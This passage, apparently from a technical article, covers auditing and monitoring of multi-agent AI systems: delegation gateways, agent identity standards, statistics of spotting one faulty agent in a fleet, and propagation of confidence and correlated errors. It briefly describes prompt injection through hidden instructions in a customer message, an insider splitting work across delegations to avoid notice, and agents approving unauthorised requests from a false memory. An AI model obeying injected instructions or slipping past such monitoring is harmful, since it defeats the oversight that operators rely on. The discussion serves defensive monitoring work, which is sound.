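They meet these by placing a gateway between the agents and their tools. When the support manager grants the refund permission, the gateway creates an identifier tied to the manager's authenticated account. It attaches that identifier to each tool call made under the permission, including calls by agents further down the chain. If an agent passes on part of its authority, the gateway gives the new delegation its own identifier and a link to the previous one. The gateway also translates each tool's operation into a common verb, such as read, write, share or invoke. The trace identifier remains as a separate, optional field.

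The record of the $180 payment would then identify the payments agent, the copy of it that ran, the delegation and the support manager. In a small test with real tool calls, the extra fields increased the average record from 341 to 588 bytes, and the gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls.

The gateway must still identify which delegation is in force. This is easy if each run of an agent serves only one. But when the customer asked about a lamp and an overcharge in the same message, one orchestrator held both permissions in one context, and its model selected which payment to make for which reason. The gateway received two similar calls. It could rely on the agent's own label, but Mishra and Sharad treat labels from agents as untrusted hints. A safer design would probably start a separate run for each delegation, though this would require more handoffs.

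### No delegation, or no record

An empty delegation field in an ordinary log can mean that nobody delegated the action or that the identifier got lost. If a call reaches the gateway without a delegation, the gateway records the call and marks it "unbound/unknown" instead of leaving the field empty. An investigator can then distinguish a payment that the gateway recorded but couldn't assign from one that never reached it.

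The mark still doesn't distinguish a payments agent that acted with no authority from one that had the support manager's authority but lost the identifier in a queue. To tell these cases apart, the shop would have to label legitimate exceptions, such as nightly jobs that run without a delegation, and investigate every other unbound call as a fault.

The absence of any records is informative only if every call must go through the gateway. Mishra and Sharad suggest comparing the records with a list of the tools the agents should be using, which at least shows where the coverage ends.

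### Authorized and still wrong

With the gateway in place, the shop would know that the $180 refund was made under the support manager's delegation. The amount would still be wrong, even though it was within the $200 limit the manager had set. The authority graph doesn't show whose mistake caused the loss.

The gateway doesn't check intent either. If a customer's message contains hidden instructions and the agent obeys them, the gateway assigns the resulting actions to whichever delegation was active. The agent did use that authority, so the record is accurate, but a reader of the log could easily conclude that the support manager wanted the result. NIST also warns that people who get too many requests from agents start to click "allow" without thinking, so a recorded approval may not show intent.

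The records can still help reviewers find actions worth checking. In one of Mishra and Sharad's examples, a user asks for a summary of fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales data, searches the customer database, opens a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a large Slack channel. These actions are all recorded under one delegation identifier, so a reviewer can see that the agent opened a new kind of resource, the pay table, without a new grant of authority. The reviewer then has to decide whether the agent needed the table.

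An insider who wants to avoid notice can split the work among several delegations. Ten short delegations might each read one confidential document, and an eleventh might share them, so no single delegation looks alarming. A search for all of that person's delegations would still find all eleven, unless the insider used other people's accounts.

### Following the data while the agents run

In *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Pathak and Jain (2026) use similar records to stop violations during a run. They add fields to OpenTelemetry spans for the kind of data, its sensitivity, the jurisdiction and the chain of agents that have handled it. A rule engine reads the spans and can raise an alert, redirect the work or cut an agent off.

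In the paper's main example, an order agent sends a European customer's personal data to a shipping agent, which forwards it to an analytics agent in the United States. A check on the first handoff passes because the data has not yet gone to the United States. A check on the second also passes because the shipping agent's message no longer shows where the data came from. Only a record of the whole chain reveals that European data has left Europe.

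Pathak and Jain tested this on five agents that handled online orders, with 250 deliberate violations among 5,000 operations. Their system prevented 98.3% of the violations, compared with 78.8% for checks at each agent's boundary. The boundary checks used default settings and had no access to the record of the chain, so the gap reflects the value of that record more than the quality of the rest of the system. The system acts a median of 127 milliseconds after a span ends, so it can stop the next step but not the one the span describes. For example, a warning based on the `pay_refund` span would arrive after the refund had been paid.

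Pathak and Jain report a higher rate, 99.7%, for 12,000 traces with no planted violations. The roughly 37 misses are 0.3% of all the traces, but their paper doesn't state how many traces contained a violation. If only some did, the share of violations prevented was lower than 99.7%. In about nine of the misses, a timeout or retry had cut off the record of the chain.

Pathak and Jain also look for missing records, using a statistical model of the order in which each type of agent normally produces its records. The model detected 92.3% of omissions, while a simple count of events detected 71%. Most of the omissions the model missed involved retries and fallbacks that were absent from its training data.

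Their records don't identify the person behind an action. An event includes the sending and receiving agents, and permissions belong to agents. This is enough to decide whether data may go to the United States, but it wouldn't distinguish the support manager's refunds from the finance director's if the same agent paid both. Agent logs rarely include information about permissions. Wang and colleagues survey sixteen logging approaches and describe three that record it, including these two.

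### Identity standards for agents

Standards bodies are working on how to give each agent an identity and a limited, provable grant of authority, a step that comes before logging. Most of this work builds on OAuth, the standard that lets a person give an app access to an account without sharing the password. The app receives a token and presents it with each request.

OAuth can already list the earlier agents in a chain, but the relevant standard treats that list as information only, according to *AI agents and the multi-hop delegation problem* by WorkOS, a company that sells login software. The service that receives the token must base its access decision on the current agent and the token's main contents. An investigator could still use the list if the service logs it. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stronger version in which the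 token contains a cryptographically verifiable record of each delegation. This is close to Mishra and Sharad's third requirement.

That proposal is one of several dozen drafts on agent identity and delegation before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and most never become standards. One that has advanced is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which an IETF working group has adopted. It applies existing standards to agents. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), from Anthropic, builds on the same framework for platforms that run many agents per customer. Each agent would get an identifier that the platform never gives to another agent, which would help the shop tell its forty payments agents apart.

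Better tokens don't automatically improve logs. According to *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), another individual IETF draft, no standard yet defines a portable record of which agent used whose credential, for what operation, and through which chain of delegations.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how to handle agents that act on behalf of others and how to link their actions to a human authorization. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, but in November NIST's demonstration project was still only planned.

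The project will start with agents inside a single enterprise and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. The harder case may be when the shop's payments agent belongs to another company. Reece (2026) explains in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing mechanisms assume a single trust domain and few handoffs. The payment company would have to accept an identifier that the shop created, check it, and return it with its own records.

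## Why fleet-wide averages hide a single faulty agent

Even if every payment carries a delegation, an engineer still has to know which payments to check. With a hundred refunds in progress at a time, nobody reads every trace, so operators watch metrics such as the fleet's overall error rate. That rate may hardly change when one agent among many starts to fail.

### One faulty agent among fifty

Suppose a company runs 50 agents, and each handles 200 tasks a day and gets 2% of them wrong. If one agent's error rate jumps to 12%, it makes about 24 errors a day instead of 4. The fleet then makes about 220 errors a day instead of 200, so its error rate only rises from 2% to 2.2%.

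Whether anyone can notice this depends on how much the figures vary by chance, which the standard error measures. For an average over *n* tasks, the standard error is σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of a single task's result. When each task is either right or wrong and 2% are wrong, σ is √(0.02 × 0.98), or 0.14. The table compares the faulty agent's record with the combined record of *N* = 50 agents, where δ is the rise in the faulty agent's error rate.

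| | Agent's own record | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | *n* = 200 | *Nn* = 10,000 |
| Rise in the error rate | δ = 10 points | δ/*N* = 0.2 points |
| Standard error | σ/√*n* = 0.99 points | σ/√(*Nn*) = 0.14 points |
| Rise, in standard errors | δ√*n*/σ = 10.1 | δ√*n*/(σ√*N*) = 1.4 |

Averaging over 50 agents divides the effect of one agent's fault by 50 but the noise by only about 7, the square root of 50. If the fault raises the fleet average by 1.4 standard errors, few operators would investigate, because a rise at least that large happens by chance on about one day in 13. In a fleet of 400, the same fault would raise the average by only 0.5 standard errors.

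Waiting helps a little, because if nothing else changes, the shift in the fleet's figure reaches about 3.2 standard errors after five days. By then, however, the faulty agent has got about 100 extra tasks wrong.

### A small fault in every agent

Records of single agents, by contrast, can hide a small problem that affects the whole fleet. If an update to the underlying model raises every agent's error rate from 2% to 2.5%, each agent makes five errors a day instead of four. That is a rise of about 0.5 standard errors, which nobody would notice. The fleet makes 250 errors instead of 200, a rise of about 3.6 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance.

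If *k* of a fleet's *N* agents have the same fault, the fault's signal-to-noise ratio in the fleet-wide average is *k*/√*N* times its ratio in one faulty agent's record. In a fleet of 50, the two ratios are equal when about seven agents are faulty.

Engineers who monitor networks of sensors have the same problem. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (Yang, Eckley and Fearnhead, 2024) describes two common rules. A maximum rule raises an alarm when the most unusual sensor passes a threshold, and works best when few sensors have changed. A sum rule adds up the evidence from all the sensors, and works best when most have changed. In theory, the boundary between "few" and "most" lies near the square root of the number of sensors. Simulations of ten sensors in *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time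 Series* (2021) roughly fit this, with the maximum rule faster when one or two sensors were affected and the sum rule faster when three or more were.

In *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, Xie and Siegmund (2012) simulated 100 data streams, some of which rose by one standard deviation. They set every detection rule to give a false alarm about once in 5,000 steps, then measured the average number of steps each rule took to detect the change.

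| Streams that changed | Maximum rule | Sum rule | Mixture rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 52.3 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 18.7 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The paper's own mixture rule assumes that about 10% of the streams have changed and gives little weight to those that look normal. The sum rule in this test ignores streams that have fallen, so they can't cancel out the one that has risen. A plain average lacks that protection and would take much longer to reveal a single faulty stream.

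An operator can also run two detectors at once and split the permitted false alarms between them. Xie and Siegmund tried this with 400 streams, using one detector tuned to changes in 2% of the streams and another to changes in 33%. When two streams changed, the pair detected the change in 22.9 steps, compared with 27.1 for a single detector tuned to a percentage in between. When 160 streams changed slightly, the pair took 12.3 steps and the single detector took 14.4.

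These simulations assume the streams vary independently. Agents in one fleet often share a model, tools and customers, so their error rates can rise and fall together. If the whole fleet's underlying rate typically drifts by 0.4 points from day to day, the rise to 2.5% in every agent moves the fleet's figure by only about 1.2 standard errors, down from 3.6. The single agent at 12% still stands out by about 9 standard errors in its own record. Comparing each agent with its peers on the same day removes most of the shared drift, but it also hides any fault they all share.

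### Slow agents and percentiles

Operators often monitor response times with a percentile instead of an average, such as the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of requests finish. In this example, 49 agents have a median response time of 4 seconds, with the skewed (log-normal) spread that is common for response times. The fiftieth agent handles 2% of the traffic and slows down until its requests take between 40 and 90 seconds, with a median of 60.

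| All requests together | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 10.0 seconds | 11.3 seconds |
| 99th percentile | 14.6 seconds | 60 seconds |

The slow agent's requests are the slowest 2% of all requests. The slowest 5% therefore consists of those requests plus the healthy agents' slowest requests, which make up the other 3%, so the overall 95th percentile rises only to about the healthy agents' 97th. The slowest 1% is now the slower half of the slow agent's requests, so the overall 99th percentile equals that agent's median.

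How much a faulty agent affects a fleet-wide average depends on its share of the traffic. In a fleet of 400 equally busy agents, each one handles 0.25% of requests, so a single slow agent would barely change even the 99th percentile of latency. When that percentile does jump, it shows that some requests are very slow, but not which agent handled them.

### When the mix of tasks changes

A fleet's average can improve while every agent in it gets worse. This can happen when one agent handles easy requests and another handles hard ones.

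| | Share of tasks before | Success before | Share of tasks after | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 50% | 95% | 80% | 93% |
| Hard requests | 50% | 60% | 20% | 55% |
| Fleet | 100% | 77.5% | 100% | 85.4% |

Both agents have declined, but the fleet's success rate has risen by almost 8 points because more of the work is now easy. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in combined data reverses within each group. The operator can remove the effect of the changed mix by applying the new success rates to the old mix of tasks. This gives 74%, so the agents' decline lowered the fleet's success rate by 3.5 points, and the easier mix raised it by 11.4.

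In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the paradox in real data on 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from five coding agents. They asked whether projects accepted (merged) more pull requests when the record named a co-author, usually a person who had worked with the agent.

| | Share with a co-author | Merged with a co-author | Merged without |
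|---|---|---|---|
| All five agents | 32.0% | 53.8% | 79.8% |
| Codex | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Copilot | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Devin | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% |

In the combined data, human help appears to reduce the chance that a pull request is merged by 26 percentage points. But Codex produced 65% of the pull requests, had a high merge rate, and rarely listed a co-author. The comparison is therefore mostly between Codex working alone and Copilot or Devin working with people. When Copilot and Devin are analyzed separately, each one's pull requests were merged much more often with a co-author than without.

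An operator who only splits the data by agent may still reach a wrong explanation. When Yu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same project, Devin's gap shrank from 33.5 points to 1.6. Copilot's gap was still 36.2 points, but more than half of its solo pull requests were marked as unfinished drafts. Among pull requests with several saved changes, Copilot's gap was 4.8 points, which could easily be chance. That comparison included only 38 of Copilot's solo pull requests, so it could have missed a real effect of up to about 22 points.

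The mix of tasks can also change within a single agent's work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends tracking each agent's error rate and notes that a sudden spike may come from a fault in the agent or a change in its inputs. To tell these apart, the operator needs to know the type of task as well as the agent's name.

### Faults that averages hid in deployed systems

There seem to be few published measurements of one faulty agent inside a large fleet. But Anthropic has described faults that affected only part of its traffic, and the same arithmetic applies to them.

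In August 2025, a bug began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Even if all of those requests had failed, the overall failure rate would have risen by less than one percentage point. But a user who reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again with their next message, so some users had a much worse experience than others. A routine change on 29 August sent more traffic to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Two other bugs overlapped with this one and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints looked random.

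Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar problem in spring 2026. Three changes to the company's coding agent affected different parts of the traffic at different times, and together they looked like a vague general decline. One bug affected only sessions that users had left idle for more than an hour, and made the software discard the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn after that. It got past code reviews and automated tests, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm it.

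In another of the three changes, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning for all users because some had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this about a month later, after users said they preferred the more intelligent setting as the default.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), published in March by the organisation Crew Scaler, lists many ways in which combined figures can hide a fault. These include dashboards that show only averages, load-balancer figures that merge all copies of an agent, and trial releases that give each agent too few tasks. In one example, an agent's error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, but the fleet's rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.15%, far below a typical alert threshold of 5%. The list comes from threat modelling rather than measurement, with a language model proposing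 threats and a human expert reviewing them. At least one example is wrong. In it, an experiment improves nine agents by 5% and worsens one by 95%, and the average supposedly improves, but with equal weights it falls by 5%.

Separate figures for each agent don't help if nothing counts the errors. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. The system's automated indicators stayed green in all of them, and a separate chart for each job would have stayed green too. In one incident, an error page ended up in the stored data, and a language model turned it into a confident news analysis about a crisis at a software company. A person reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures, and some lasted up to 60 days. Wu runs the system and chose only incidents with a silent phase, so the study can't show how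 common such incidents are.

### Fifty tests and their false alarms

Checking every agent separately brings more false alarms. An operator might set the alarm at a daily error count that a healthy agent reaches less than 5% of the time. For an agent that handles 200 tasks a day with a normal error rate of 2%, that count is 8. Fifty healthy agents will then cause about 2.5 false alarms a day, and tracking ten metrics for each agent may raise that to about 25.

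The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. For 50 agents, an allowed chance of 5% becomes 0.1% per agent, and the threshold rises to 12 errors.

| 50 agents, 200 tasks each per day | No correction | Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that trigger an alarm | 8 | 12 |
| Chance of a false alarm on a given day | 92% | 4% |
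| Chance of catching an agent at 12% that day | over 99% | over 99% |
| Chance of catching an agent at 5% that day | 79% | 30% |

The correction hardly delays the detection of a severe fault, but it does delay the detection of a moderate one. The corrected test also requires enough tasks per agent. With 20 tasks each in a trial release, it would catch even the agent at 12% only about one time in five.

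Without the correction, most alarms would be false even on a day when one agent really was at 5%. The other 49 agents would cause about 2.4 false alarms on average, so only about one alarm in four would be genuine. Tests of detectors can hide this problem because faults are much more common in the test data than in normal operation. According to *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), attacks or other anomalies often make up 16% to 59% of the test cases.

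*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* analyses another method, which counts the agents with unusual results instead of looking only at the most unusual one. On an average day, two or three of the 50 healthy agents will reach 8 errors. Eight agents will do so by chance on fewer than one day in 200, so if that happens, something is probably wrong, even if none of them reaches 12. The method can reveal a moderate fault in a few agents sooner than the Bonferroni correction, but it doesn't show which of the eight are faulty.

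### Agents that leave no baseline

All these tests compare an agent with its normal behaviour, so the operator has to know what is normal. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises operators to establish a baseline for each agent workflow before switching on anomaly detection. Yang and colleagues' method also needs past data from every sensor to estimate its usual average and how much it varies.

The baseline estimate also has error. If it is calculated from *m* past tasks, the standard error of the comparison is σ√(1/*n* + 1/*m*). With 200 past tasks, the agent at 12% is about 7 standard errors from the baseline instead of 10, and with 20 past tasks it is about 3.

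An agent that an orchestrator creates for a single task has no history. It produces one result, right or wrong, which is almost no evidence of whether its error rate was 2% or 12%. Even a long-lived agent may have little usable history. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that Agentverse, a hosting platform with more than 36,000 registered agents, kept logs only for a limited recent period and offered no way to search them.

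### Grouping agents by what they share

An operator can solve part of this problem by combining the records of similar agents. If an orchestrator creates 200 temporary agents with the same instructions and gives each a single task, their combined record is as long as that of one agent with 200 tasks. Role, model and prompt version are natural ways to group agents, because a fault in any of these affects the whole group.

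Metrics for groups of agents can also reveal faults that are hard to see in the metrics for a single agent or the whole fleet. In the table, ten of the 50 agents receive a new prompt that raises their error rate from 2% to 4%.

| Data the operator checks | Tasks | Rise in the error rate | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with the new prompt | 200 | 2 points | 2.0 |
| All ten agents with the new prompt | 2,000 | 2 points | 6.4 |
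| Whole fleet | 10,000 | 0.4 points | 2.9 |

How clearly a rise shows up depends on how the agents are grouped. If the ten agents were spread evenly over five roles, two in each role of ten, grouping by role would show a rise of only 1.3 standard errors in each role. The operator therefore needs several groupings. OpenTelemetry has fields for the model's provider and for the name of a prompt, such as `analyze-code`. A developer may edit a prompt without renaming it, so the operator should also record a version number.

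Averaging metrics across agents works badly when only one agent is faulty. If one of forty copies of the payments agent has a damaged configuration, the fault is about six times harder to see in the average of all forty than in that copy's own record.

Partial pooling estimates an agent's error rate as a weighted average of its own rate and its group's, with more weight on its own rate as it completes more tasks. For an agent with *x* errors in *n* tasks, in a group with error rate *r*, the estimate is (*x* + *mr*)/(*n* + *m*). The group's rate gets the same weight as *m* tasks of the agent's own record, and *m* is larger when the agents in the group have similar true error rates. The table uses *r* = 2% and *m* = 200, which suits a group whose agents' true error rates typically differ from *r* by about one percentage point.

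| Tasks | Errors | Agent's own error rate | Estimate with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 24 | 12% | 7.0% |
| 2,000 | 240 | 12% | 11.1% |

Partial pooling moves each agent's estimated error rate toward the fleet average, especially when the agent has completed few tasks. One error in ten tasks then doesn't look alarming, while 24 in 200 still does. But the estimate understates a real fault until the agent has completed many tasks, so partial pooling is more useful for deciding which agents to inspect first than for judging how bad a fault is.

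### The cost of many labels

To break a metric down by agent or group, the monitoring system attaches labels to it and stores a separate series of numbers for each combination of label values. Five roles, three models and four prompt versions give at most 60 series per metric. Adding the IDs of 50 permanent agents increases that number only moderately, because each agent usually has one role, one model and one prompt version at a time.

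IDs for temporary agents create many more time series. If the fleet creates a new agent for each of its 10,000 daily tasks, every metric gains 10,000 new series a day, each with a single value. Nguyen and colleagues include this on their list because it can overwhelm Prometheus, a widely used system for storing metrics, and leave the operator unable to monitor any of the fleet.

One way to avoid this is to have each agent's instrumentation run its own test and report the result only when it passes a local threshold. Yang and colleagues designed such a method for sensors. In their simulations, it transmitted far less data and performed about as well as sending everything, at least for large changes. The method suits permanent agents better than temporary ones because each agent still needs a baseline.

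A simpler way is to label metrics only with lasting properties, such as role, model and prompt version, and to record the agent's ID in the spans. When a group's error rate rises, an engineer can search the spans to find which agents made the errors. This depends on how many traces the operator keeps. At a sampling rate of 10%, the search would find only two or three of the faulty agent's 24 daily errors.

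## What happens to confidence and quality scores when agents are combined

To compare agents' error rates, an operator must know which answers were wrong, and often relies on automatic scores to find out. A confidence score estimates the probability that an answer is right, and a quality score grades how good an output is. Either score can be accurate for each agent but misleading about the group.

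### Where confidence scores come from

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. For example, about 80% of answers scored 80% should be right. But a calibrated score can still be useless for finding mistakes. An agent that is right 95% of the time and scores every answer 95% is perfectly calibrated, but its wrong answers get the same score as its right ones. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a lower score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the score separates right and wrong answers perfectly.

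| Source of the score | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model says how sure it is | Models tend to sound too sure |
| Token probabilities | The operator reads the probability the model gave to each token it wrote | Mixes doubt about wording with doubt about facts |
| Agreement between samples | The model answers several times, and the score is the share of matching answers | Costs several runs and misses errors the model repeats |
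| A second model as judge | Another model rates the answer | The judge may make the same mistake |

Stated confidence is the easiest of these to obtain, but training on human feedback biases models towards confident answers, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that hedging words don't reliably match a model's underlying certainty either.

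All four methods could give the $180 refund a high score. The records agent copied the figure correctly from its tool, and a judge who saw the same tool output would agree with the figure. Sampling would help only if the operator repeated the agent's whole run, including its choice of database, because some runs would then return $120 and the disagreement would warn the operator. Repeating only the summary would give $180 every time.

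### A chain of five agents

Suppose five agents work one after another. Each is right 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and no agent can repair an earlier mistake. The result is right only if all five are right, which happens 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time. With ten agents the chain succeeds 60% of the time, and with twenty, 36%. The average and lowest agent scores are still 95% in every case.

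Multiplying the scores is correct only if the errors are independent. The chain succeeds 95% of the time if all five agents fail on the same 5% of tasks, but 75% of the time if no two fail on the same task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that errors across an agent's steps are correlated, because each step builds on the agent's own earlier output. The product is therefore a rough estimate, though usually better than the average.

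The result also changes if later agents can repair errors. If an agent receives a correct input with probability *q* and repairs a wrong one with probability *c*, its output is correct with probability 0.95*q* + *c*(1 − *q*).

| Chance that an agent repairs a wrong input | Success of the five-agent chain | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77% | 95% |
| 20% | 85% | 95% |
| 50% | 91% | 95% |
| 80% | 94% | 95% |

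However, an agent that questions its input may also change a right answer to a wrong one. If looking for errors makes each later agent spoil 15% of correct inputs instead of 5%, then even with a repair rate of 50% the chain succeeds only 77% of the time, the same as if agents spoiled 5% and repaired nothing.

Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the risk of error while allowing for both kinds of change in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their model uses each message and the receiving agent's reply, and learns separately how the exchange affects the risk when the sender was right and when it was wrong. In tests on four-agent systems running small Qwen3 models, it raised the AUROC for the final answer by about 0.05 on average, compared with an estimate that used only the last agent's text and confidence. On medical questions with the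 smallest model, the AUROC stayed close to 0.5. Because the estimate requires the receiver's reply, it can help an operator choose which runs to repeat but can't be used to warn the receiver before it replies.

### How a guess becomes a fact

An agent can't allow for uncertainty that earlier agents don't pass on. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between three search queries. It might give them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, or 36%, 34% and 30%. Either way it sends only the first query, so the next program can't tell a firm choice from a near tie.

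Memory systems can remove doubt even when an agent has expressed it. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that turn conversations into stored facts. In the test conversations, someone mentioned that Alice was an administrator. She had held that role but lost it in a session the memory system never saw. Both products stored an unqualified statement that Alice had been promoted to administrator. An agent that relied on it then approved 69% of her requests with one product and 75% with the other, including every request above her real level of access. When the correction was in the same conversation, the agent approved none of those requests. Kwon tested only 16 requests per condition and built the scenarios to make the memory decisive, so the rates don't show how often this happens in practice.

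Kwon also put different wordings of the false claim directly into the prompts of five models. With a flat statement, every model gave unauthorised approvals in 81% of cases. The wording "probably an admin" reduced the rate to zero for two Claude models and to between 24% and 40% for the other three. Naming a user as the source of a flat claim made a large difference to only one model.

Adding a warning afterwards worked less well. The label "unverified" had no effect on some models. An instruction to distrust the memory made the agents refer every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. Giving the agent a reliable staff directory to check solved the problem for all three models Kwon tested with it. In the shop, the equivalent would be to check the live database before each payment.

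Passing a confidence score along with an answer may not help much. According to *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), the score can be passed on without the information about what it refers to. If the records agent is 97% confident that it found the right order, the payments agent may read this as 97% confidence in the amount. A note such as "$180 in last night's copy, live balance not checked" would show the payments agent what to verify.

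In a follow-up method, *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the sending agent passes on a set of possible answers with a weight for each, plus some of the model's internal representation of them. The receiver revises the weights as new evidence arrives. *LProp* had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations when compared with four other methods on four question sets and two models. On one set of yes-or-no questions with Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.80 and the best alternative scored 0.70. The method needs training examples with known answers and access to the model's internals, which operators of commercial models usually lack.

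Errors also become harder to recognise as agents rework them. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) put 346 wrong figures into the first agent's output in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. In one example, the first agent gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second calculates an increase from the wrong figure, the third attributes the increase to supply-chain problems, and the fourth approves the analysis as sound. GPT-4o, without access to the sources, flagged 72% of the wrong figures in the first agent's output but only 51% in the last agent's.

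### What ten votes are worth

Instead of chaining agents, an operator can ask several agents the same question and take the majority answer. The share of agents that agree then looks like a confidence score, but its reliability depends on ρ, the average correlation between pairs of agents' errors. ρ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents always fail together.

The average of *N* independent votes, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/*N*. If the errors of any two votes have correlation ρ, the variance is (σ²/*N*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), so the votes are as informative as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten agents with ρ = 0.5 give about as much information as 1.8 independent agents (10/5.5).

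| Error correlation ρ | 3 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | Upper limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Recent measurements fall mostly in the middle of this table. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested up to 67 models on several kinds of question. The last column applies the formula to each measured correlation.

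| Task | Models | Mean error correlation | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relation between two sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 15 | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 0.53 | 1.9 |

In Kohli's sentence test, the panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, and better vote weighting closed at most 11% of that gap. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time; if their errors were independent, the figure would be about 0.02%. People also disagree about many of the sentence pairs, but on a subset where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

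Voting can give worse results than using the best single model. On questions about Colombian law, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models both got a multiple-choice question from a standard benchmark wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

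Voting works better when there are many possible wrong answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that if the wrong votes are spread across different answers, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes.

The formula is also limited because pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the agents fail together. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time and every pair of them is uncorrelated. All three may be wrong together in 25% of cases or never. Chen found that all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice as many as a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted. No method that selects one of the models' answers can get those problems right.

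### Choosing a different model as the checker

Operators often try to reduce shared errors by using models from different developers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calculates how much this can reduce them. If two checkers each wrongly accept a share *p* of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim with probability *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

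| Error rate of each checker | ρ | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the drop from 0.36 to 0.26 when they paired models from different families, using classifiers that read the models' internal activations. Halving each checker's error rate helps much more than this drop. In the same study, pairing across families lowered the share of false claims that both checkers accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

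Choosing models by how differently they behave works somewhat better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen this way with equally capable groups. The more diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though on one broad knowledge test the rate fell only from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100.

An operator can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. But the test misses a shared error when both agents accept the same false claim and reject its opposite. This would happen in the shop if two agents from different developers both read last night's copy of order 7731.

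### When the final answer hides the steps

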